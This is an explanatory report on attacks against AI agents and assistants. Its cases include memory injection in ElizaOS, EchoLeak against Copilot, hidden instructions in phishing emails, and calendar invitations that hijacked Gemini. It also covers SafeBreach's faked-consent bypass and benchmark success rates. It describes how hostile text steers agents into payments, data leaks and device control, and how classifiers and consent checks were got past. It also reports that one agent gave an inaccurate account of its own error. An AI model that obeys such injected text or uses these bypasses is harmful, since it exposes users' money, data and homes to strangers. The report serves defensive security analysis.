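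Shaw Walters, who created ElizaOS, responded in comments to Ars Technica that administrators can require validation and authentication before an agent pays. Tech Brew's *AI agents may be vulnerable to financial attacks* (2025) reports this response and Patlan's reply that the attack defeats defences based on a user's role, because when an administrator orders a transfer, the money goes to the attacker. Patlan is right about checks on who requests a transfer, but a check on where the money is going would still work.

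elizaOS's current documentation, *Memory and State*, describes more separation between conversations. Each record includes its author and its "room", the conversation it came from. By default the software builds the model's context from the last 32 messages in the current room, and agents that share memory need permission to read, write or delete records. It isn't clear whether the developers made these changes because of the study.

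With this design, a message on Discord should not normally appear in a conversation on X, but a false record could still mislead other people in the same room. In one example in the documentation, an agent saves facts from conversations to a common knowledge base and later searches it without filtering by room. Recording who wrote a message helps only if the software uses that information, for example by leaving strangers' messages out of the context for a payment.

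Researchers have since described similar attacks on other memory systems. *InjecMEM* (2026) presents a way to plant a memory in a single interaction, without access to the database, so that later questions on a chosen topic get the attacker's answer. *Your Agent's Memories Are Not Its Own* (2026) examines forged records of an agent's decisions, which can lead the agent to skip a safety check that is recorded as already done. That attack requires write access to the memory, perhaps through a compromised plugin.

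The same paper argues that an agent that always rechecked its stored reasoning would lose the efficiency that memory provides. That objection is reasonable for long chains of reasoning, but ordinary code can look up a balance or compare two addresses in a moment, so payments don't need to depend on memory for either check.

### Lobstar Wilde's gift

Nik Pash, an OpenAI employee, built Lobstar Wilde with OpenClaw, an open-source agent framework. Around February 20, 2026, he gave the agent an X account and a wallet with $50,000 in SOL, the currency of the Solana blockchain. Its task was to turn this into $1 million, according to HodlFM (2026). Strangers then created a memecoin, a token whose value depends mostly on jokes and attention, and named it LOBSTAR after the agent. They directed trading fees to the agent's wallet and gave it about 5% of the token's supply, all without Pash asking.

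The agent had a habit of answering people who begged for money on X. It would buy a few hundred dollars' worth of LOBSTAR, send it to one of them and post a mocking comment. On February 22, a user called Treasure David wrote that his uncle had tetanus because of a lobster and needed 4 SOL, or about $320, for treatment. The agent sent him everything it held, 52,439,283 LOBSTAR (Chloe, 2026, *"Uncle was pinched by a lobster" tricked out of 440,000 dollars*).

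### A lost session or a misplaced decimal

In *My lobster lost $450,000 this weekend*, a retrospective published under the name pashpashpash, Pash blames a crash. He explains that OpenClaw stores an agent's long-term notes in files, separately from its current conversation. When a conversation gets too long, OpenClaw prompts the agent to save important facts to the files and then summarises the older messages.

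This time the agent had produced a tool name of more than 200 characters, and the model provider rejected the whole conversation. Summarising the conversation required the same model, so that failed too, and OpenClaw never prompted the agent to save anything. Pash had to start a new session.

The agent still had its personality and notes, but it had never written down that it owned some 52 million LOBSTAR. Pash told it to catch up by reading its old conversations. From these it picked up the habit of sending tokens to people who begged for them, but it didn't learn that it had been given the LOBSTAR. When Treasure David asked for money, the agent bought about $300 worth of LOBSTAR and only then checked its balance. It assumed the entire balance was what it had just bought, and sent it all.

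An X user called Branch had already suggested a different explanation. Software records token amounts as whole numbers of tiny units, and the number of decimal places varies between tokens. Branch thought the agent had meant to send 52,439 tokens, worth about 4 SOL, but had used the wrong number of decimal places and sent 1,000 times as many. HodlFM quotes Branch as saying that LOBSTAR has six decimal places and USDC nine. SOL, not USDC, has nine, but confusing SOL with LOBSTAR would produce the same error.

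Pash's explanation is more convincing because it accounts for the amount. The agent sent its exact balance, which a decimal error would have matched only by coincidence. Branch's figure for the intended transfer, 52,439 tokens, is the actual transfer divided by 1,000. That many tokens were worth between $250 and $440, depending on the price used, so the match with 4 SOL is only approximate.

Pash's account is incomplete. He quotes the error message from the crash but not the record of the transfer, which could show how the agent arrived at the amount. He also says that knowledge of the gift existed only in the old conversation, but the agent read the old transcripts after the restart, so the information may have been available to it.

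MEXC reports that the agent gave its poor arithmetic as the cause, but a model can produce a plausible explanation without access to the real cause. According to the machine-written summary in OECD's *AI Trading Bot Accidentally Transfers Entire Crypto Holdings Due to Misinterpretation* (2026), the agent misinterpreted the request, whereas Pash's account is that it understood the request and was wrong about its own purchase.

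### What the transfer cost

Pash values the tokens at about $450,000 and HodlFM at $441,788. ForkLog (2026) reports a value of $250,000 at the time of the transfer and $440,000 after the price recovered, which may explain the difference.

Treasure David sold all the tokens within about 15 minutes for roughly $40,000. LOBSTAR had only about $300,000 in liquidity, according to MEXC, so a sale this large drove the price down sharply. The agent could hardly have sold its holding for much more, so $40,000 is a better estimate of the immediate loss than any of the paper values.

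The publicity then pushed the price up. SolanaFloor's *The Hardest I Have Ever Laughed* later valued the same tokens at almost $550,000. Pash says trading fees had brought the wallet to more than $300,000 by the end of the day. Some people suspected a publicity stunt, but HodlFM found no public confirmation.

### Unrequested gifts in the accounts

The gift caused trouble because the agent used its balance, which included the gift, to work out how much it had bought. The gift contained no hostile instruction and was not disguised as something else. Without it, the same mistake would have cost the agent little more than the $300 it had meant to give away.

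A balance shows how much a wallet holds but not where the money came from. Suppose a café's agent sends half of each day's takings to the café's co-owner and calculates the takings from the increase in its wallet's balance. If a stranger donates $2,000, the balance will be correct, but the agent will count the donation as sales and send the co-owner an extra $1,000.

Pash recommends checking the balance before and after a transaction. This would have prevented his agent's mistake, but it can still give the wrong amount if a gift arrives between the two checks. Taking the amount from the purchase record is safer, because that record shows how many tokens the purchase delivered.

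The ElizaOS attack worked because somebody had planted a false record. Lobstar Wilde's records were accurate, but the agent drew the wrong conclusion from them. Treasure David's story may have been untrue, but he asked openly for 4 SOL and had no apparent plan to get more.

### What a ledger outside the model would have changed

The blockchain doesn't record which payments the owner wanted or what each sum is for. Ordinary code could record both in a separate ledger that the model can read but not change.

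For Lobstar Wilde, such a ledger could have kept the gift apart from the tokens meant for beggars. The ledger would have survived the crash, and the payment code could have refused any transfer larger than the amount set aside. This would have worked whether the cause was a lost session or a misplaced decimal. Showing the agent its correct balance would not have been enough, because it saw that balance and still made the mistake.

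In the ElizaOS case, comparing the agent's memory with the blockchain could have exposed a false claim about a past payment, because no matching transaction would exist, but not a false instruction about future payments. To stop such an instruction, the code could check that the address in the transaction matches the one in the user's request. If the request gives only a name, the code could take the address from the owner's list of payees.

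These comparisons would not have stopped the researchers' first attack, in which they openly asked the agent to send ether to their address. Stopping that attack, like stopping the Bankr theft, requires a rule about who may order payments.

*Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) reports that loading a saved copy of the whole system, including its files, restored an agent's local state in cases where rewinding the conversation did not. But the copy doesn't include changes to a wallet made after it was saved, so the software also has to fetch the current balance when it restarts.

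Restarts can also preserve information that should have been discarded. In 25 of 63 cases in the same paper, an abandoned line of work changed a protected decision even though its text was no longer in the request. The server had kept some of the model's internal calculations, and rebuilding them fixed every case. The paper also found that validating an agent's outside actions before carrying them out reduced irreversible mistakes.

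Records outside the model can also help after a loss. Hua, Tsuchiya and colleagues (2026) propose in *Holding Agents Accountable with Verifiable Agent Insurance* that companies deposit money to back specific promises about their agents, such as a maximum payment. The agent's software records each action, and an independent verifier checks the record if a user makes a claim. If such a promise had limited Lobstar Wilde to $500 per transfer, the verifier could have confirmed that the transfer broke the promise without deciding which of the two explanations was correct.

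In tests on three benchmarks, the system detected a violation in 63.6% of the runs that contained one. The detection rate rose to 79.8% when the software recorded permissions and other important details in a structured form. The insurance would not reverse a transfer, and would cover the full loss only if the agreed payout was large enough.

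## EchoLeak and hostile email sent to AI assistants

Office assistants also bring old text back into a model's context, including email from strangers. In 2025 researchers found a flaw, called EchoLeak, through which a single email could make Microsoft 365 Copilot, the AI assistant in Microsoft's office software, leak its user's confidential data. Nobody is known to have used EchoLeak against a real victim, but by October 2026 criminals were adding instructions for AI assistants to their phishing emails.

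### How Copilot finds an old email

A language model doesn't have access to a company's files by default, so when a user asks Copilot a question, the software searches for relevant material and adds it to the question before sending both to the model. This method is called retrieval-augmented generation. The search can cover the user's mailbox, stored files, internal websites and Teams chats (Ravia, 2025, *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration*).

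The search looks for similar meanings as well as matching words. Microsoft describes an index that stores each text as a vector, a list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings have vectors close together. If a user asks for the email in which a colleague praised a vendor's design work, Copilot also looks for words such as "elated" and "amazed". Microsoft turns this indexing on automatically. Administrators can exclude some files and sites from it but can't disable it.

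Suppose Priya, who works in finance, asks Copilot how a planned acquisition is going. Copilot's search might return the confidential contract, notes from last week's meeting, and an email about acquisitions that a stranger sent three weeks ago. All three enter the model's context. If the email contains instructions, the model may follow them while it has access to the contract, even if Priya never opened the email.

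Copilot retrieves only material that its user has permission to read. This stops Priya from seeing her colleagues' salaries, but it doesn't protect her from the stranger, because she is allowed to read both the contract and the email. The permission check doesn't stop one document from influencing what the model does with another.

### EchoLeak

Aim Labs, the research team at Aim Security, reported EchoLeak to Microsoft in January 2025. Microsoft released a first fix in April, but new problems appeared in May, according to The Decoder. Microsoft completed the repair that month, and the flaw became public on June 11. Copilot runs on Microsoft's servers, so customers didn't have to install anything.

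An attacker needed only to send an email and wait for the recipient to ask Copilot a question that led it to retrieve the email. Aim Labs calls the attack zero-click because the victim did nothing unusual. Sender authentication would not have prevented it, since the attacker could send the email from any address, including an authenticated one.

Ravia, who led the research, writes that the attack could leak anything in the model's context, including the chat history and whatever Copilot had retrieved. Microsoft describes the danger more narrowly, as a leak "in certain conditions" of "limited data to which the victim already has access". Both descriptions can be right. The leak was limited to the context, but the context often contains confidential material because people ask Copilot about their work.

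GCVE (2025), a public database of software flaws, lists EchoLeak as CVE-2025-32711, with a severity score of 9.3 out of 10 from Microsoft and 7.5 from the US National Vulnerability Database. Both organisations judged that the attack was easy to carry out remotely and required no action by the user. Microsoft's score is higher because the company also judged that the attack could reach beyond the faulty component and alter some data.

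The US cybersecurity agency CISA had recorded no exploitation as of June 14, 2025, and Microsoft said no customers had been affected. Outsiders can't easily check either claim, because the attack runs inside Microsoft's service.

It is less clear whether customers could have protected themselves. Ravia writes that, to the best of Aim Labs' knowledge, no administrator setting would have prevented the attack. But Aim Security's co-founder Adir Gruss told Cybersecurity Dive that Copilot's default configuration left most organisations at risk, which suggests some other configurations were safer.

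Willison (2025), a programmer who commented on the EchoLeak research when it came out, had already seen similar attacks on a dozen products. *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) therefore overstates the attack's novelty in calling it the first known case of a prompt injection used to extract data from an AI system in commercial use. Most earlier attacks needed some help from the victim. In the 2024 attack on ChatGPT's memory, for example, the user had to ask ChatGPT to view a malicious link, whereas EchoLeak required only a normal question about something else.

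### The protections that failed

Copilot had four kinds of protection that should have stopped the leak:

- An injection classifier screened incoming text for planted instructions.
- A filter removed links to outside websites from Copilot's answers.
- A similar filter covered images, which matter because a browser loads them without a click.
- A list of permitted domains, called a content security policy, told the browser which sites it could load images from.

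The classifier was meant to keep hostile instructions away from the model. The other three defences controlled what data could leave, so they should have contained the attack even after the model had followed the email's instructions. Aim Labs got past all four. It also kept the malicious email out of the sources that Copilot cites, so even a careful user would not have seen where the attack came from.

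Ravia thinks classifiers are hard to train because injections can be about any topic and in any language, and there are few good collections of real ones. Willison emphasises stopping data from being sent out. He uses the term "lethal trifecta" for a system that has access to private data, reads content from strangers and has some way to send data out. An assistant for office email needs the first two to do its job, so it is usually most practical to block the third. EchoLeak worked even though Microsoft had tried to do this in three ways, so it takes more care than it seems to.

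Aim Labs coined the term "LLM scope violation" for untrusted text that makes a model use trusted data without the user's consent. Willison doubts that this old pattern needs a new name. Ravia would presumably reply with his article's comparison to stack overflows, a type of memory error. Naming that type precisely helped programmers develop a specific defence against it. The new term at least suggests a rule that software could enforce: an email from outside the company should have no influence over documents from inside it.

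### The defences that Reddy and Gujral propose

Reddy and Gujral's case study contains the most detailed list of defences against this kind of attack. It also estimates which of them would stop data from leaking without a click:

| Defence | How it works | Expected to stop a zero-click leak |
|---|---|---|
| Separated prompt | Labels mark outside text, and the model is told not to obey it | No |
| Internal sources by default | Copilot uses outside email only when the user asks for it | No |
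| Restricted answer format | Software removes any link, image or code that the format doesn't allow | No |
| List of permitted links | Software removes links to all other sites | Yes |
| Strict content security policy | The browser contacts only a few approved servers | Yes |
| Signed media proxy | Images load only through a server that checks a signature on each address | Yes |
| Human review | A person approves the use of outside content | Yes |
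| Monitoring of outgoing data | Software looks for personal data and suspicious addresses | No |

These are Reddy and Gujral's opinions. They mention "our tests" when they explain the table, but they also call it theoretical and state that they ran no experiments. Microsoft already had a content security policy, so whether the policy is "strict" matters a great deal.

The study also contradicts itself about internal sources. It predicts in a table that using them by default would not stop a zero-click leak, but argues in the text that EchoLeak "fails by design" if Copilot never uses strangers' emails to answer questions about internal projects. The argument in the text is more convincing, because a model can't follow instructions in an email it never receives. Attacks would still be possible under this rule when the user asks for outside email, or when an attacker writes from a colleague's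 hijacked account.

Such a rule would also make Copilot less useful. Priya could not ask whether a supplier's new quote fits her department's budget, because the quote came from outside and the budget is internal. Reddy and Gujral would allow this if she explicitly asked for the outside email. They say Microsoft's patches reportedly added options to keep outside messages away from Copilot in some situations.

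Labels are less disruptive but weaker, since Ye and colleagues found that models respond more to how a text sounds than to its label. Reddy and Gujral also recommend using a second model to check inputs and outputs, running regular attack tests, and notifying the user when an answer draws on an outside source. The notice would have helped with EchoLeak only if ordinary software, rather than the model, had added it, because the model's own citations were unreliable.

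### Later flaws in Copilot

Fixing EchoLeak did not end the problem. Public databases list at least three more Copilot flaws that could have disclosed information in the following year:

- August 2025, with a severity of 8.2, according to INCIBE's *CVE-2025-53787* (2025)
- October 2025, with a severity of 9.3, according to STAR Labs' *CVE-2025-59252* (2025)
- March 2026, with a severity of 7.1, according to STAR Labs' *CVE-2026-26133* (2026)

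STAR Labs lists both of its entries as not exploited. The entries are too brief to show whether a stranger's email could have triggered any of the three.

On June 15, 2026, the security company Varonis disclosed an attack on the search function in the business version of Copilot (*SearchLeak*, 2026). The victim had to click one link, which an attacker could send by email or chat. Copilot then searched the victim's mailbox, calendar and files, and the results went to the attacker. The link led to a genuine Microsoft website, so tools that block suspicious links were unlikely to stop the attack.

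SearchLeak combined three weaknesses, only one of them specific to AI. Varonis notes that web developers have known about the other two types for years. As with EchoLeak, a filter on Copilot's output and a list of permitted domains both failed. Varonis recommends that defenders sanitise an answer before the browser displays any of it, and check what each permitted site can do. Who owns a site is a poor guide to its safety, because in both attacks the data left through a permitted site that belonged to Microsoft.

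Microsoft fixed the flaw and classed it as critical, though it gave the flaw a numerical score of only 6.5, while the US database gave it 7.5, according to The Hacker News' *One-Click Microsoft 365 Copilot Flaw Could Have Let Attackers Steal Emails* (2026).

Varonis also advises users to inspect links before clicking, especially long ones to Microsoft 365. This advice is hard for users to follow when the website is genuine.

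### Phishing emails for two readers

Researchers demonstrated EchoLeak and SearchLeak, but criminals have tried something simpler. In October 2026 the email security company Barracuda described a phishing campaign in which a single message addressed both a person and their AI assistant. Mascellino (2026), in *Attackers Hide AI Prompt Injections Inside Phishing Emails*, reports that the email looked like internal correspondence, with the same mailbox as sender and recipient. It came from a public-sector domain, which helped it get past filters based on sender reputation.

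The recipient saw a password-protected attachment, with the password in the email, an older trick for getting files past scanners. The email also contained hidden instructions for the assistant to present it as legitimate or urgent. Someone who had sensibly ignored the email might then find it near the top of an inbox summary.

In another Barracuda example, an invoice email contained a hidden instruction for the assistant to add a false priority action to its summary, telling the reader to change a supplier's payment details. An employee who did so would send the next payment to the attacker. Arntz (2026), in *Phishing emails are baiting your AI assistant*, points out that the summary would present a stranger's request as a recommendation from a tool the employee trusts.

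Barracuda did not say how widespread the campaign was, and neither account mentions an assistant that obeyed or a company that lost money. Arntz adds that hidden text may never reach the model, depending on how the assistant's software prepares an email. The campaign is therefore good evidence of what criminals are trying, but not of how well it works.

A second security company, Sublime Security, soon reported something similar. On October 22, it saw invoices for about $88,000 that carried hidden instructions for email agents (Trent, 2026, *Prompt Injection Goes After the Inbox*). Most went to financial controllers, who can approve payments. Apart from the hidden text, the emails were ordinary invoice fraud. They appeared to come from the chief executive or a co-founder of the recipient's company, included a fake earlier conversation, and offered a 10% discount that was about to expire.

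Hidden text in an email doesn't always target an AI. When Microsoft searched for AI instructions in emails in early 2026, it instead found finance-themed phishing that used invisible characters to evade filters. Counting emails with hidden text would therefore overstate the number of attacks on assistants.

Barracuda recommends several defences, including removing hidden text before a model reads the email and requiring human approval for payments and changes to suppliers' details. Approval works only if the person checks the change independently, rather than approving it because the assistant listed it as urgent.

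### How a leaked inbox costs money

The quickest way for a thief to make money from a leaked inbox is to reset the passwords of the owner's other accounts. Varonis says SearchLeak could expose reset links and security codes, which could let an attacker take over those accounts. In its demonstration, Varonis extracted the subject line of an email, where such codes sometimes appear. Codes and links usually expire quickly, so they are much less useful to a thief if they leak days later.

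Account details can remain useful to an attacker for years. If someone has emailed themselves the private key to a cryptocurrency wallet, anyone who reads that email can empty the wallet. A password for a payment service is less dangerous if the service has a spending cap or requires a second form of login.

Leaked invoices help fraudsters write convincing emails. Suppose Priya's company owes a printer $40,000 on the 15th. A fraudster who obtains the invoice learns the printer's name, the amount, the due date and who normally writes, and can send a believable email on the 12th with "new" bank details. Australia's Cyber Security Centre says that small businesses often rely on trust and email when bank details change instead of verifying the change independently, according to Dynamic Business' *The new phishing trick aimed at the AI reading your inbox*.

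An assistant can also help someone who has already broken into a mailbox work faster. Barracuda's *AI-enabled email accounts could become the ultimate insider threat* (2026) describes a controlled attack in which the intruders used the victim's own Copilot to learn quickly who worked for whom and which conversations were under way, without reading through weeks of old messages. They then had it draft an email to the chief executive in the victim's style.

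In all these cases a person still has to make the payment or the thief has to log in somewhere. EchoLeak could only leak data, because the Copilot it targeted could not send email on its own. An agent that pays invoices can make the payment itself. If it takes bank details from the latest email, a fraudster needs only a plausible invoice, without hidden text or leaked data. Restricting payments to a checked list of payees prevents this, provided somebody phones the supplier on a number the company already has before editing the list.

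## Calendar invitations that took over Gemini

A stranger's calendar invitation can go straight into the user's list of appointments. In 2025 three researchers showed that text in invitation titles could make Gemini, Google's AI assistant, delete an appointment, leak the names of the user's other meetings or open the windows of a flat. They ran every experiment on their own accounts, and none of the attacks stole money.

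### How an invitation gets into a calendar

Google Calendar can display an invitation among the user's own meetings before the user has accepted it. The sender writes the title and description as free text. Gemini reads the titles, descriptions, attendees and times of events when the user asks about their schedule, according to SiliconANGLE's *Indirect prompt injection in Google Gemini enabled unauthorized access to meeting data* (2026). A question about today's meetings makes Gemini read today's entries whatever they contain, whereas EchoLeak worked only if Copilot's search retrieved the attacker's email.

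Google's *Manage invitations in Calendar* describes three settings for when an invitation appears:

- "From everyone" adds every invitation sent directly to the user's address.
- "Only if the sender is known" adds invitations from the user's contacts, people in the same organisation, and anyone the user has interacted with before.
- "When I respond to the invitation in email" adds nothing until the user replies.

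Google introduced the second option in July 2022 to reduce spam (Google, *Prevent spam by adding invitations from known senders only to your calendar*, 2022). Invitations from unknown senders still arrive by email, so an assistant that reads the inbox may find the same text there. The option also doesn't protect users from people they know, such as a former friend or a jealous spouse.

Sources disagree about which invitations Google Calendar adds automatically by default. thenote.app's *New admin controls for adding invitations to Google Calendar*, a summary of a Google announcement of August 2026, gives the default as "From everyone". Calendly's *How to allow Google Calendar invitations from unknown senders*, updated in September 2026, says Google adds events only from people the user has interacted with. The default may vary between accounts, since organisations can choose their own. For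 example, Mount Holyoke College's *Manage Google Calendar to block spam* gives the college's default from December 2025 as "known senders only".

Users can override their organisation's default for adding events to calendars (Google, *Automatically add events to calendars*). Since August 2026, administrators can also limit which settings users can choose, according to thenote.app. Google added a way to block individual senders the same month (Google, 2026). Blocking a sender removes the current event and stops new invitations from them, but it can't prevent their first invitation.

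### Five classes of attack

*Invitation Is All You Need!* (Nassi, Cohen and Yair, 2025) describes attacks on the Gemini web app, the Gemini mobile app and Google Assistant, which runs on Gemini. In each product, a central model called the orchestrator plans the task and starts specialised agents for services such as Gmail, Calendar and Google Home.

Google had designed this system to contain attacks. The agents couldn't see each other's context, and only the orchestrator could start an agent. But each agent sent its results to the orchestrator, so the title of a malicious invitation reached the model that could start all the others.

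The researchers describe 14 attack scenarios in five classes, and rate the risk of each:

| Class | What the attacker influences | Outcomes and risk ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Short-term context poisoning | Gemini's answers in the current conversation | Abusive message (high), spam (medium), phishing (very high) |
| Long-term memory poisoning | Information Gemini saves about the user | Disinformation (low) |
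| Tool misuse | Other functions of the agent that read the item | Deleted event (medium) |
| Automatic agent invocation | A different agent, such as Google Home | Opened windows (critical), boiler or lights switched on (high) |
| Automatic app invocation | Other apps on an Android phone | Live video call (critical), leaked emails (critical), worm (critical), leaked meetings (very high), location tracking (high), file download (medium) |

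The paper reports new experiments for only 11 of the 14 attacks. For disinformation, it cites earlier work by the security researcher Johann Rehberger. For phishing and the worm, which would spread by emailing the victim's contacts, the researchers argue that both would work using methods they had already demonstrated.

Some attacks also exposed less than their names suggest. The email attack leaked only a subject line, and the calendar attack leaked the titles of six meetings. The location attack relied on the phone's internet address, which typically reveals a town or neighbourhood. The video call invaded the victim's privacy more seriously, because it streamed live video from their phone.

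The paper doesn't give success rates. *The Promptware Kill Chain* (2026), a later analysis of several such attacks, notes that this attack works only if the user asks about their calendar, and may fail even then.

### How the researchers rated the risk

The researchers adapted their method from a standard for car cybersecurity. They first rate an attack's impact on the user's finances, daily activities, safety and privacy, each from negligible to critical, and keep the highest rating.

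They then score the attack's likelihood from 0 to 3 on six factors, where a higher score means an easier attack, and take the average. By the paper's definitions, a typical attack here scores:

- 3 for equipment, because a laptop is enough
- 2 for expertise, because it requires the skills of a computer science graduate
- 3 for opportunity, because the attacker can try at any time
- 2 for knowledge, because the attacker needs the victim's email address
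- 3 for preparation, which takes less than a day
- 2 for user interaction, because the victim only has to do something routine

The average is 15/6 = 2.5, and 2.4 or higher counts as "very likely". A table then combines likelihood and impact into a risk rating. For example, a "very likely" attack with a moderate impact is a high risk.

Nassi and colleagues report that 73% of the threats pose a high to critical risk. Ten of the 14 outcomes have that rating, which is 71%. The published figure matches 11 of 15, so the researchers probably counted the video call twice, because they launched it both by invitation and by email.

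"Very likely" here means easy to carry out, not common. Andy Wen, who manages security products for Google Workspace, told Wired that real prompt-injection attacks were "exceedingly rare" and that no malicious hackers had exploited these flaws (*Hackers Hijacked Google's Gemini AI With a Poisoned Calendar Invite*, 2025). He also said the researchers had changed the default setting for who could add invitations to the calendar. The researchers replied that some of the attacks also worked through an email's subject or a document's title, which that setting doesn't control.

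The ratings are also of little use for judging financial risk. All the high ratings were based on privacy or safety. Phishing had the largest financial impact, which the researchers rated as moderate, meaning a loss of less than $1,000.

### Why the delay matters

An invitation does nothing until the user asks about their schedule, which may be days after it arrives. In the attacks on home devices and phone apps, Gemini first listed the user's events and acted only after the user's next ordinary reply, such as thanking it.

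The second delay bypassed a safeguard that stopped an injection from immediately starting an unrelated agent. Rehberger had demonstrated this weakness in Gemini in February 2024, a year before the new study reached Google.

An attack is harder to detect when the harmful action comes some time after the hostile text. Testing an invitation on arrival may reveal nothing, just as an email sandbox misses a file that does nothing harmful during the test. A system that checks only the user's latest message will find a polite reply. The user may not make the connection either, as ChannelNews' *Gemini AI Hijacked via Google Calendar in Smart Home Attack* points out. Someone whose shutters open after they thank an assistant has little reason to suspect a calendar entry from last week.

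One remedy is to base the check on the whole conversation. Once outside text enters the conversation, the software can require approval for any sensitive action, however many messages later.

But delaying the action also makes approval less reliable, because the action then directly follows a message from the user. Software that looks for consent in the conversation may mistake an unrelated "yes" or "thanks" for permission. Even if Gemini asks a clear question, a user who has just made a request may assume the question is about that request. Approval is more reliable when ordinary software displays the exact action, such as "Open the living-room window", and waits for the user to press a button.

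### Google's fixes

Nassi and colleagues reported the attacks to Google on February 22, 2025, and Google asked for 90 days to fix them. Google's *Mitigating prompt injection attacks with a layered defense strategy* (2025) describes five protections built into Gemini:

- Classifiers look for malicious instructions in emails, files and other material, and remove what they find.
- Reminders placed around this material tell the model to keep to the user's task.
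- A filter removes suspicious links and refuses to display images from outside websites.
- Gemini asks the user to confirm risky operations, such as deleting a calendar event.
- Notices tell the user when one of these defences has stopped an attack.

The researchers say these protections were missing or ineffective when they did the study. Wen told Wired that the research had "accelerated" their introduction.

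In a statement printed in the paper, Google calls the scenarios "theoretical", although video recordings show them on its own products. The company says it reran the original attacks and many variations to confirm that the fixes worked. It gives no success rates from before or after the fixes, so outsiders can't tell how much safer Gemini became.

The fixes didn't stop every attack through calendar invitations. In January 2026 the security company Miggo disclosed another flaw, which Google had already repaired. Hostile text in an invitation's description could make Gemini create a new event containing summaries of the victim's private meetings, according to SecurityWeek's *Weaponized Invite Enabled Calendar Data Theft via Google Gemini*. The data left through a calendar entry, so a filter for suspicious links would probably not have stopped it.

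Gavish (2026), in *Google Workspace’s continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections*, acknowledges that indirect prompt injection isn't a problem "you 'solve' and move on". He describes a cycle in which Google collects new attacks, uses AI to generate variations on them, retrains its classifiers, and compares results with and without each defence. Google can change fixed rules, such as those on confirmation or which tools may follow one another, much faster than it can retrain a model. Gavish reports that attacks on Gemini now succeed less often, but doesn't say by how much.

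### What the researchers expected to remain

Nassi and colleagues proposed defences that overlap with Google's. They would require confirmation whenever an operation involves outside data, limit how many tools the assistant can use in one step, and keep each agent's context separate.

They also suggest running each request twice, once with the outside material and once without. If the user asks about today's meetings, both runs should produce a list. If the run that includes the invitation also tries to open a window, the software asks the user before continuing. This could catch an attack that no classifier recognises. But legitimate requests may also produce different actions in the two runs. An assistant asked to pay the latest invoice can't do so in the run without the invoice, so the software would have to ask every time.

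The researchers had not tested these defences together, but estimated that they would leave no risk higher than medium. They assumed that an attacker would then need advanced AI skills, a cluster of processors, inside knowledge of the defences and several months. On their scale, that lowers the average likelihood to 7/6, or about 1.17, just below the 1.2 at which an attack stops being "unlikely". One extra point on any factor would have moved every attack up a category.

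The researchers also warned of attacks that work without the user asking anything, because some assistants summarise notifications as they arrive. An attacker could put hostile text in a public place, such as a restaurant's name on Google Maps, and wait for any user's assistant to read it.

Schneier (2025) is more pessimistic in *Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks Against LLM Assistants*, arguing that there is "no way to block them as a class" and that a solution requires new fundamental science. Wen hopes that layered defences will eventually reduce the problem enough that ordinary users needn't worry about it. Both could be right, since a company can make attacks rare without making them impossible.

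### Phone notifications

SafeBreach, the security company where Yair works, soon found that phone notifications could also carry an attack. Its *Gemini's Secret Affair* (2026) describes attacks on Gemini's voice assistant on Android, which can read notifications aloud. Any app that lets a stranger trigger a notification, including WhatsApp, Slack and ordinary text messaging, could deliver the hostile text, and calendar settings do not affect this route.

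Because of Google's earlier work, Gemini refused every time the researcher tried the original delayed method. But the new safeguard seemed to use the latest exchange in the conversation to decide whether the user had agreed to an action. The researcher found a way to make that exchange look like consent while the user believed they were answering a different question.

This restored most of the earlier outcomes, including control of home devices and live video. It also produced two that the 2025 team had failed to achieve: saving false information in Gemini's long-term memory and scheduling a daily task. It could also make Gemini read out a fake message as though it came from one of the user's real contacts, which could deceive a driver who can't look at the screen.

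SafeBreach reported the flaw on August 17, 2025, and Google confirmed on November 14 that an improved classifier had stopped the attacks. Google made the fix on its servers, and the researchers found no evidence that anyone had exploited the flaw, according to TechRepublic's *Malicious WhatsApp, Slack Alerts Could Have Exposed Millions of Android Users*. SafeBreach published the details in June 2026.

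The flaw is fixed, but SafeBreach considers the design unsafe because one model still receives instructions from both the system and the user. A classifier that recognises this trick does not change that. The episode also casts doubt on the assumption that beating improved defences would take months and a cluster of processors, since SafeBreach describes trial and error and mentions no special equipment. However, Google's defences differed from the set that Nassi and colleagues had assessed.

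### What would carry over to payments

An assistant that can make payments would have the same weakness if its developers built it as Google built Gemini in early 2025. The text of an invitation could reach the model that decides when to start the payment agent. An attacker could use a delayed trigger to make a payment as well as to open a window, and could fake consent just as easily if the assistant inferred it from the conversation. These problems come from how the parts are connected, so other assistants with the same design probably have them too.

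The idea that an invitation could be used to steal money is conjecture. Nassi, Cohen and Yair list cryptocurrency theft in their website's FAQ as a possible result of such attacks in general, but they didn't demonstrate it. A bank or payment service may require a PIN or a separate login that the assistant doesn't have. Developers might also protect payments more strictly than other tools. Google seems to have given Gemini's long-term memory this kind of extra protection, although SafeBreach later got past it.

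Nassi and colleagues recommend telling users what the assistant has done and giving them a button to reverse it. That works for a boiler or a set of shutters, but it would be less useful for payments because a cryptocurrency transfer usually can't be reversed. They also suggest a countdown with a cancel button, which would work better for payments if the user is watching.

An invitation might also cause a wrong payment without containing any instruction. Suppose Priya's assistant pays the registration fees for events in her calendar. If it assumes she agreed to every entry, it could pay for a conference she has never heard of. The assistant could avoid this mistake by paying only for events she has accepted. We know of no test of this scenario.

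## How current agents perform when tested with hostile items

In several experiments in 2026, researchers sent hostile emails, files and messages to AI agents and counted how often the agents did what the attacker wanted. The best recent models resist nearly all simple attacks. Agents do worse when an email seems to come from a colleague, is adapted to the model, or contains false data instead of an instruction. The researchers who hijacked Gemini through calendar invitations gave no success rates, and neither did Google.

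### Email, files and chat on a live agent

*LivePI* (Zhao, Bhaskar and Dobriban, 2026) tested OpenClaw, the framework behind Lobstar Wilde, on a real server. The agent had working test accounts for Gmail, WhatsApp, Slack and Telegram, and a Solana wallet with a small balance. The attacks were meant to make the agent send cryptocurrency to the attacker, find and email wallet secrets, forward a summary of private emails, turn off the firewall, or download and run a program.

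The researchers tested five models once on each of the same 169 cases. An attack counted as successful only if the hostile item influenced the agent and the agent achieved the attacker's goal. Another model judged whether each attack succeeded, and the researchers also checked sent emails, transaction records and changed settings.

| Channel | Cases | Claude Opus 4.6 | Kimi K2.5 | GPT-5.3-Codex | GLM-5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
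|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Email | 50 | 2% | 6% | 20% | 6% | 12% |
| File on the agent's computer | 50 | 0% | 12% | 34% | 50% | 30% |
| Public web post | 50 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 20% |
| Group chat | 15 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Code repository | 4 | 50% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
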